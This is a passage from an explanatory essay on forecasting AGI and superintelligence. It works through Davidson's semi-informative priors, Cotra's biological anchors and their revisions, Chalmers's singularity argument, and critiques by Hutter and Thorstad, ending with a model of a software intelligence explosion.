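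For AI, a trial is a calendar year of research and a success is AGI. By 2020 there had been 64 failures. Adding the two imaginary trials gives one success in 66, so the probability of success in the next year is 1/66. The probability of failing in all of the 16 years up to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which equals 65/81, or about 0.80. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

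Davidson thought this was too high. The rule gives the first trial a 50 percent chance of success, so someone applying it in 1956 with one-year trials would have put the chance of AGI at 50 percent within a year and 91 percent within ten. The result also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. The ten-year figure is 83 percent with two-year trials and 99 percent with one-month trials.

### The general formula

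Davidson chose the probability of success on the first trial, f, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. He kept one imaginary success but allowed any number of imaginary failures, b, so f = 1 / (1 + b). Laplace's rule is the case where b is 1.

After m failed years, the probability of success in the next year is 1 / (1 + b + m), and the probability of failure is (b + m) / (b + m + 1). To find the probability of failing for n more years, multiply n fractions of this kind. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves (b + m) / (b + m + n). The probability of success within those n years is therefore

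P = n / (b + m + n).

Davidson's central choice for f was 1/300, which makes b equal to 299. With 64 failed years behind and 16 to come,

P = 16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 16/379, or about 4.2 percent.

The same calculation in 2026, assuming that nobody has built AGI, has 70 failed years and 10 to come, so P = 10 / (299 + 70 + 10) = 10/379, or about 2.6 percent. The denominator stays at 379 because each passing year moves from n to m. The probability of AGI by 2036 therefore falls by 1/379 each year without AGI, whether AI stagnates or improves enormously.

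Most of this fall comes from the approaching deadline. Looking 16 years ahead from 2026 still gives 16/385, or about 4.2 percent. Past failure has little effect when f is low. Davidson illustrated this with a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. A traveller who first put the chance of rain on a given day at 1/2 would now put it at 1/12, while one who started at 1/50 would only lower it to 1/60. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against building it by 2036. Someone whose probability was below about 5 percent must have expected from the beginning that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

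The next table shows how much the estimate depends on f. The second column gives the period within which a person in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving. The last column applies the formula to the century Nielsen considered, 2011 to 2111, which follows 55 years without AGI.

| First-trial probability | Even odds within | By 2036, from 2020 | By 2036, from 2026 | 2011 to 2111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
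| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 12% | 64% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% | 7.8% | 49% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% | 39% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| 1/3000 | 2,999 years | 0.5% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

Davidson preferred values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, which give a chance of about 9 to 39 percent for Nielsen's century. The 9 percent figure is close to Nielsen's lower limit of 0.1, so a quite different argument gives that limit some support. The formula doesn't support Nielsen's upper limit of 0.9, because even with f close to 1 it gives at most 100/155, or 65 percent. Defending 0.9 would require evidence that Davidson left out, such as how capable AI systems have become.

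### Where the first-trial probability comes from

To choose f, Davidson considered four reference classes, which are sets of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because he had picked fields that succeeded, he lowered the implied chance to a conservative 25 percent within 100 years, which corresponds to an f of 1/300. His optimistic estimate, a 50 percent chance within 50 years, gave 1/50. He thought it would be hard to justify less than a 3 percent chance after a century of sustained effort, so he set the minimum at 1/3000.

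Another class was developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two in history and that they were more likely in years of faster technological progress. AGI is only one development that could have this effect, so its annual probability should be lower than that of the whole class. This gave an upper limit of 1/130. He then considered all the transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If there were ten and each had a high annual probability of success, there should be several transformations per decade, which seemed unrealistic. This gave an upper limit of 1/100, but he put very little weight on the exact number.

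The best data came from mathematical conjectures, the cases least similar to building AGI. The research group AI Impacts had found that mathematicians have about a 1/170 chance per year of resolving a given notable conjecture, but Davidson doubted that proving a conjecture has much in common with building AGI.

He called all four arguments "fairly weak" and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. This matters because f is the most important input. The formula is exact, but it starts from a judgement about how things should have looked in 1956, so its probability for 2036 is no more certain than that judgement.

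A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* went further and called the whole method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could sensibly estimate. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection, and didn't think that AGI research literally consists of independent trials with a constant chance of success. In an appendix, he argued that the formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI might need, and that his choice of inputs affected the answer more than the distribution's shape. That is a fair answer about the mathematics, but it doesn't make the first-trial probability, f, any easier to estimate.

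He also tested whether the answer would change if AGI required several independent achievements. He gave each its own formula and adjusted the inputs so that the probability of finishing all of them within the first 100 years stayed the same. Requiring two achievements raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and requiring 100 raised it to 6.9 percent. The estimate rises because researchers were unlikely to have completed every achievement in the first decades, which leaves more of the probability for later ones. This supports Nielsen in his dispute with the anonymous commenter, because adding steps need not lower an estimate if the forecaster keeps the overall probability sensible.

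Allowing that AGI might be impossible makes little difference either. Suppose someone in 1956 gave this a 10 percent chance. If AGI is possible and f is 1/300, the probability of not having it by 2020 is 299/363, or 0.82. Not having it by 2020 then raises the probability that it is impossible only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82), or about 12 percent. The estimated chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 3.7 percent.

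### Researchers and computing power

Calendar years are a crude measure of effort, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers had spent on AI. If the field had grown at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, this definition would have given the same result as counting calendar years. But the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by about 11 percent a year over two decades.

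At that rate, each calendar year contains about two and a half times as many trials as in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 160 and the 16 future years as 40, so the formula gives 40 / (299 + 160 + 40), or 8 percent. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but when b is large the added chances matter more. When Davidson raised the growth rate he treated as typical from 4.3 percent to 8.6 percent, the estimate fell to 5.1 percent.

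He also defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As of September 2020, the record was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, for the language model GPT-3, at a cost of around $4.6 million. Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036. The record would then grow about 2,000-fold if spending on the largest system rose to $100 million, or about two-million-fold if it rose to $100 billion. He averaged several models and got 11 percent for the lower spending and 20 percent for the higher. His overall central estimate was 15 percent.

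He gave calendar years, researcher-years and computation initial weights of 30 percent each, and gave the other 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then reduced the weight of versions in which AGI had a high chance of arriving before 2020. His final estimate was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 percent chance by 2100. More sceptical inputs gave 1 and 5 percent, and more optimistic ones gave 18 and 35 percent. He said he chose the weights by intuition.

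Davidson deliberately ignored how close AI systems were to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. The research group METR found that by early 2026 systems could complete tasks that take people hours, so the omission may now make the formula's answer too low.

### Hardware for a human brain

More than two decades earlier, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom had used computing power to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. He first estimated how many operations per second (ops) a computer would need to match a brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses that carry signals about 100 times a second, and he allowed 5 bits per signal. The product is about 10¹⁷ ops. He considered this close to the most a computer would need, since the brain seems to do much of its work redundantly.

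His lower figure came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who had compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges in images. Moravec scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and got 10¹⁴ ops, a thousandth of the higher figure. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. To reach the lower figure of 10¹⁴, computers had to become about 67 times faster, or double in speed about six times. Bostrom assumed that each doubling would take 12 to 18 months, so he expected computers to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008. He expected them to reach the higher figure, which needs about 16 doublings, between 2015 and 2024. He also made what he called a "wild guess" that within about 15 years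 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers to imitate them.

The prediction for the lower figure was right. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ ops, but he knew of no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. The upper estimate had become less secure. A Swiss project to simulate brain tissue in far more detail implied about 2 × 10¹⁹ ops for a whole brain, 200 times Bostrom's maximum. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 figure for a brain emulation at the level of spiking neurons, cited in Grace (2015), was around 10¹⁸. Moravec also became more cautious. Grace notes that in 2009 he thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, seemingly because hardware costs had been falling more slowly, although Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown.

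Bostrom's argument is a reason to question Davidson's count of failures. He thought AI researchers in the 1970s could not have succeeded, because their computers performed only about 10⁶ ops, comparable to an insect. If so, the early failures are weak evidence about the chance of success with adequate hardware. Davidson allowed for this by also starting the count in 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable. With an f of 1/100, the later start raises his estimate for 2036 from 8.9 to 12 percent, but with an f of 1/300 it raises it only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent.

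### Cotra's biological anchors

A computer fast enough to run a human-level AI may still be far too slow to create one. Modern AI systems acquire their abilities through training, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, in response to data. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated the total computation needed for training. Cotra warned in her 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

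*Grokking Bioanchors*, from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, summarises the method. Cotra asked when a project could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model whose copies would affect the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution. Her probabilities aren't strictly about human-level AI, since a system could transform the economy while remaining worse than people at many things. They also concern only one way of building transformative AI, by training a very large model.

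Cotra's low anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Davidson put this at 10²⁴ FLOP by multiplying a colleague's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by about 10⁹ seconds. Epoch AI's summary starts from a higher figure, about 10²⁷ FLOP, and gives Cotra's final median as 10²⁸. One reason to go above the brain's own computation is that human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

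Cotra's high anchor is the total computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm. The median for this anchor is 10⁴¹ FLOP, 10¹³ times the lifetime anchor.

Cotra put most of the weight on anchors in between. Three of them assume a model that processes information about as fast as a brain and has a number of parameters typical for a neural network of that power. They differ in how long a task must run before anyone can tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse, which Cotra called the effective horizon length. Learning from 1,000-second tasks takes 1,000 times as much compute as learning from the same number of one-second tasks. Her horizons ran from one second to 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. Another anchor sets the number of parameters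 equal to the number of bytes in the human genome.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

### From computation to a probability by year

To turn these anchors into dates, Cotra forecast how much training computation a project could afford each year. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and eventually level off. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.

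In a simplified version of the calculation, each anchor is a single number. If a project in some future year can afford the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, it has enough compute for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. Their weights add up to 60 percent, so the probability of having enough compute for transformative AI by that year is 60 percent. Cotra used a wide distribution around each anchor, which makes the probability rise smoothly instead of in jumps. Her model put the probability of transformative AI at about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

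Davidson tried an even simpler conversion. He assumed that AGI would need at least 10²¹ FLOP, enough to run a brain-sized program for two weeks while fixing its faults. He then spread 80 percent of the probability evenly over the 20 factors of ten between this and the evolution anchor, giving each 4 percent, and assigned the remaining 20 percent to higher amounts.

By 2020, GPT-3 had covered about two and a half factors of ten of the range without producing AGI, which rules out 10 percent of the probability and leaves 90. With spending of $100 million, the record for training compute in 2036 would be another 3.3 factors of ten higher. Those factors hold 13 percent of the original probability, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 13/90, or about 15 percent. With spending of $100 billion, it is 28 percent (Davidson reported 29). Unlike his main formula, this method makes success more likely at each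 further factor of ten, because AGI must lie somewhere in the untested part of the range, which keeps shrinking.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates from Epoch AI's data that the computation available for training has since grown 3.6-fold a year. If the largest training run grew at that rate from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁶ in 2025 and 6.5 × 10²⁶ in 2026. These figures are extrapolations, not measurements of any particular model. The 2026 figure matches the amount that Davidson's $100 million scenario gives for 2036, so on this trend, AI developers reached it ten years early.

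Training runs have also passed the raw estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime. Google's language model PaLM had used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2022, as Epoch AI notes, and it did not transform the economy. A comparison with Cotra's own anchors has to account for better algorithms since 2020, because she stated the requirements in terms of that year's methods. The retrospective puts the improvement at threefold a year. After six years at that rate, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be worth about 5 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms. That is about 50 times the lifetime anchor, but only 1/200 of the short-horizon anchor and 1/60,000 of the medium-horizon one.

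At the combined growth rate of about 11-fold a year, developers would reach the short-horizon anchor in a little over two years, the medium-horizon anchor in under five, and the evolution anchor in about 11. They would probably reach Cotra's spending limit long before the evolution anchor. These estimates also assume that algorithms improve as fast for a transformative model as for the systems already measured.

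### Whether evolution sets an upper limit

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that people can't treat the success of evolution on Earth as a fair sample of how often it succeeds. They were responding to the kind of argument that makes the evolution anchor an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI. According to that argument, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with as much computation should be able to do it too.

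Suppose evolution produces intelligent life on one suitable planet in ten, or on only one in a billion billion. If the universe is large enough, intelligent beings will exist in both cases, and all of them will live on planets where evolution succeeded. People would have the same evolutionary history either way, so they can infer little from it alone about how much luck was involved. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

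The objection applies to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, which covers one planet where evolution is known to have produced intelligence. If evolution does so on one planet in a million, a search of the same quality would need a million Earths' worth of computation on average, or 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Cotra gave a 10 percent probability to requirements above her anchors, which partly accounts for this, but someone who thinks human intelligence was a great fluke should give a higher one.

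Shulman and Bostrom thought that some of the evidence avoids the problem. Humans could not ask the question unless their own ancestors had become intelligent, but they could ask it even if octopuses and crows had not. Those animals developed sophisticated learning and problem-solving on separate branches of the evolutionary tree, which suggests that such abilities don't require extraordinary luck. This evidence doesn't cover what happened before the branches separated, such as the origin of the first neurons, or the last steps to human intelligence, which no other species has taken. The strength of the objection also depends on how people should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that people should favour theories on which more observers exist, and on that view their own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

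Even if Earth was typical, a programmer who wanted to repeat evolution would have to simulate the environment as well as the nervous systems, whereas evolution tested nervous systems in a physical world that already existed. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor"* points out that this simulation would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game, the kinds of training environment that AI developers had used. The programmer would also need to define a set of possible designs that included a general intelligence and was feasible to search. 10⁴¹ FLOP is therefore a poor upper bound on the computation that AI could require. It may still be far too high as a forecast, because engineers can copy features of evolved brains without repeating the search that produced them.

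### Criticism and revisions

The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* quotes this criticism and discusses another way to combine estimates. If two normal distributions describe the same quantity, Bayesian reasoning can merge them into one whose mean gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Merging the lifetime and evolution anchors as equally precise measurements would give a peak around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ and almost no chance of either extreme, whereas Cotra's weighted mixture keeps both extremes. A mixture seems right here because the anchors are competing guesses about what matters, not repeated measurements of one thing. The choice strongly affects the probability of very early dates, which depends on the low anchors.

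Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, rejected the method. According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculations irrelevant. He also thought the 2050s were too late, because if current methods were going to take that long, researchers would probably find better ones first, an example of the first section's point about events that can happen in several ways. Cotra partly agreed. She thought her model probably underestimated the chance of transformative AI over long periods, when researchers might find other routes, and overestimated it over short periods, when regulation or other obstacles might intervene.

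Holden Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the anchors on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that if computation kept getting cheaper at the rates Cotra estimated, developers would probably go, over the coming century, from having too little computing power to run a brain-sized model to having as much as they need by quite conservative estimates. This conclusion holds whichever anchor is right, but it depends on the trend continuing. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's whole model amounted to assuming that Moore's law would continue.

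In 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A summary of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives her new probabilities as 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, become more confident that short-horizon training could be enough, and seen faster progress than she expected. Davidson's 2023 version of the model accounted for AI systems speeding up AI research, and its median was 2043, ten years earlier than the original model's.

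The Astral Codex Ten retrospective attributes most of the remaining error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she had said was the part of her model she spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation to match a model from 2012, a halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it as directly as on a simple benchmark. The retrospective compares her assumption of about 30 percent improvement a year with a measured rate of 200 percent. Over six years, the first rate makes computation about 5 times as effective and the second more than 700 times.

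Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson had expected. The medium-horizon anchor is 11 factors of ten above GPT-3, a gap that takes about 20 years to close at 3.6-fold growth and about 11 years at 10.7-fold growth. (Cotra's actual median was later than the 20-year figure implies, partly because she expected growth to slow.) When the analyst John Crox put the newer rates into Davidson's 2023 model in 2025, the model's estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

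Alexander concluded that the method worked well apart from one or two bad inputs. He found that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, hardly changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation AGI requires was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo improved on the model mainly by replacing the anchors with his own estimates.

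Cotra's error about growth rates is clear because those rates have been measured. Her anchors are estimates of how much computation transformative AI requires, which nobody will know until someone builds it. The corrected model's date of 2030 is another forecast calculated from those anchors, so it can't confirm them.

The researcher Marius Hobbhahn had identified a more general weakness while the model was still fairly new. Cotra gave the required computation a very wide range but used single values for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices, which Hobbhahn thought made the model overconfident. Although its anchors spanned 13 orders of magnitude, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026.

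## Estimates of the second step: from human-level AI to superintelligence

Davidson and Cotra estimated when machines might match people or transform the economy. Superintelligence requires a further step, which Nielsen gave a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the case for this step as a formal argument, so that critics would have to say which premise they rejected. The most important dispute since has been over the argument's claim that more intelligent machines would be correspondingly better at designing their successors.

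### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argued from three premises:

1. People will build AI "before long".
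2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow "soon after".
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow, again soon after.

He concluded that there will be AI++ "before too long". He qualified all three premises and the conclusion with "absent defeaters". The mouse comparison is a stricter standard than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so someone could reject the third premise and still expect superintelligence in Bostrom's sense if AI+ kept improving for a while before it levelled off.

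Chalmers defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades. He chose these limits to be conservative, and thought "soon after" could also reasonably mean "within years". Earlier authors had been bolder, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicted in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, on a web page he later marked as obsolete. Longer limits make the argument easier to defend but less relevant to the century Nielsen considered, since all three premises could be true even if AI++ arrived in 2300.

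A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It might be a circumstance, such as a nuclear war or an energy shortage, or a lack of motivation, including a deliberate effort to stop the research. Technical failure doesn't count, because if it did, the conclusion would be little more than a claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

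For the first premise, Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation, simulating a brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argued that the brain appears to be a machine, that people will learn to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. Penrose had argued that no ordinary computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers answered that if brains use unusual quantum processes, engineers could build another kind of machine that uses them too. Other philosophers had objected that a machine might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoided this by judging intelligence only by behaviour, since machines that merely acted superintelligent would still transform the world.

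David Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but his credence that it would exist before 2100 was "somewhere over one-half". In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he later guessed that people would be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allowed another century for the rest of the brain's structure and one more for the body and surroundings, which would put a complete emulation at around 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

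The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at reproduction doesn't give parents cleverer children. Brain emulation has a similar problem, since making a copy of a brain more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original. Learning algorithms and artificial evolution seem extendible. If emulation came first, Chalmers expected it to help researchers find an extendible method, for instance by showing them how the brain works.

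This premise looks like the safest of the three. To reject it, a sceptic would have to think that human intelligence happens to be the highest level people can create, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The leading AI systems of the 2020s also come from machine learning, which Chalmers considered an extendible method.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers based the third premise on Good's idea that a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the series must eventually reach AI++.

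This works only if an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever. Suppose AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence on some scale, and each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last. Then 49 generations are enough, because 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. But if the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never reaches 22 percent.

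Chalmers thought diminishing returns of this kind were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He replied that even among people, small differences in ability seem to have large effects on what they design. His example was that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average human designs nothing of importance. The example doesn't quite support the thesis, which concerns how intelligent the designer's creations are. Turing's computers were important, but they were far less intelligent than Turing and couldn't design anything.

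The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of exponentially shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers pointed out that his definitions require every gain to be at least δ. That answers the objection logically, but leaves open whether any real series of machines would satisfy the definitions.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers an argument parallel to Good's. A superteacher, better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, who could train better ones still, and the result would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suggested this might fail because people may not know how to train the first superteacher, because a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, or because the brain's limits may bring diminishing returns. AI designers have more freedom, because they can change the machine as well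 as what they teach it. Still, the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone can't establish that an explosion will happen.

Chalmers also gave a version of his argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. It needs only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a connection between that ability and others people care about. In principle, this process could start in a system well below human level overall. If so, human-level AI isn't strictly necessary, and a chain estimate that assumes it is will be somewhat too low.

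The symposium on Chalmers's paper drew 26 responses. He counted about four that considered a singularity likely, eleven that leaned that way or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that were wholly sceptical. He was disappointed that none of them focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might largely depend on it.

He claimed a "prima facie case" for the later premises and left readers to choose their own probabilities. Suppose someone gives human-level AI before 2100 a probability of 0.6, and then a probability of 0.8 that no defeater interferes with the later steps. If nothing interferes, they give AI+ a probability of 0.95 and AI++ after that a probability of 0.6. The result is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 27 percent. The 0.8 covers only defeaters after human-level AI, because the first 0.6 already allows for earlier disasters.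 Because each later step may take decades, the 27 percent includes cases in which AI++ arrives well into the twenty-second century.

### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter agreed with most of Chalmers's conclusions but thought Chalmers had avoided defining intelligence. Hutter had earlier helped define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. His formal measure scores every agent between 0 and 1 by its expected performance averaged over all environments, with more weight on simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. On this measure, intelligence has an upper limit, which seems to rule out an explosion.

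Hutter illustrated the problem with games. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, nobody could play more intelligently than the known perfect strategy, however fast their computer was. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take an impractical amount of computation, so players can keep getting closer to it without ever reaching it.

Whether such progress looks explosive depends partly on the scale. If a program's score, I, ranges from 0 to 1, it could instead be reported as 1/(1 − I). Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, and the reported score grows without limit as the program steadily approaches perfection. Hutter found the original scale more plausible for chess, but he acknowledged that a tiny advantage among near-perfect agents might determine which of them survive or hold power.

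A ceiling on intelligence would prevent superintelligence only if it were close to the human level. Hutter doubted that people were already near-optimal at achieving their goals, though he couldn't rule it out. Chess supports his doubt, because computers now play far better than any human even though they can't search the whole game. But chess is one narrow activity, and people might be closer to the limit in others, such as persuading someone who has already made up their mind. Overall, a possible ceiling is a weak reason to give superintelligence a low probability, because evolution would have had to stop just short of it by chance.

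### Whether speed counts as intelligence

Hutter's other concern was that people might mistake a speed explosion for an intelligence explosion. If a virtual world with software inhabitants ran twice as fast, the inhabitants would think twice as fast, but everything around them would speed up too. They would notice no change unless they could look outside, and they wouldn't make better decisions.

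If only the inhabitants speed up, they have more time to think about each observation, which should improve their decisions, but they receive less information for each hour of thought. Hutter suspected there might be a limit to what anyone could do with a fixed amount of information. He therefore predicted that faster computers would bring a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

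Chalmers replied by imagining a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He thought it would be many levels beyond people, as a human is beyond a dog. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so a team of the same size would have to work about 160 million times as fast to match it. The example is persuasive for mathematics or programming but less so for the Manhattan Project itself, which had to produce uranium and plutonium in enormous factories that faster thought wouldn't have sped up by the same factor.

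Bostrom's "weak superintelligence" is a fast mind of this kind. A reader who counts it as superintelligence should give the second step a higher probability than one who, like Hutter, requires better decisions from the same information.

### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), criticises the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad argued that Chalmers and Bostrom relied on assumptions about growth without enough evidence. Someone could accept his criticism and still expect superintelligence to arrive slowly.

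His objection to Bostrom is easiest to follow with a little algebra. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the rate at which a system improves as

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance,

where recalcitrance is the difficulty of making the system more intelligent. Suppose a constant human effort doubles a system's intelligence, I, every 18 months. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I, so recalcitrance must be falling in proportion to 1/I. If the system takes over the work and supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, the rate becomes I divided by 1/I, which is I². Anything that grows this way reaches infinity in a finite time.

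According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom based the 18-month figure on Moore's law and advances in software. Thorstad replied that over the previous fifty years, each improvement in hardware had brought a smaller return in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance was rising.

Small changes in this assumption have a large effect on how long the transition takes. Suppose a system's intelligence, I, starts at a human level of 1 and initially grows by 1 unit a year. If recalcitrance is proportional to 1/I, the system reaches 100 in just under a year. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential and the system takes 4.6 years. If recalcitrance is proportional to I, the system gains the same amount every year and takes 99 years.

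Thorstad also discussed bottlenecks, the slow parts of a process that limit the speed of the whole. If AI systems did nine tenths of the work of AI research a thousand times faster than people, but the remaining tenth, such as building chip factories, took as long as before, research overall would speed up only about tenfold. That would still be a large change, but making the AI systems even faster would add almost nothing.

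*Rebooting the singularity* defends a weaker version of the singularity hypothesis against recent philosophical critics. In this version, a period of rapid technological progress follows once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacked, because progress could accelerate for several years and stop well before any system was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Evidence for it is therefore not direct evidence for superintelligence.

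Thorstad was right to ask for evidence, but diminishing returns alone can't settle the question. Each improvement in AI may be harder to find than the last, but each also provides more or better AI researchers to look for the next one. An explosion requires the research workforce to grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

### The threshold for accelerating progress

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to compare these two rates. They asked what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research and the amount of computer hardware then stayed fixed. They called accelerating progress under those conditions a software intelligence explosion.

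They began with a simple model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Once the AI has written two papers, its software becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. Each later doubling requires more papers than the one before. The table shows what happens if the number of papers triples or increases by half each time.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if tripling | Months taken | Papers needed if rising by half | Months taken |
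|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

New ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the first, the difficulty grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows down. In the second, the workforce grows faster, and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. All future doublings would then take a total of 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, so progress in the model becomes infinite within that time, though real progress would hit a physical limit first.

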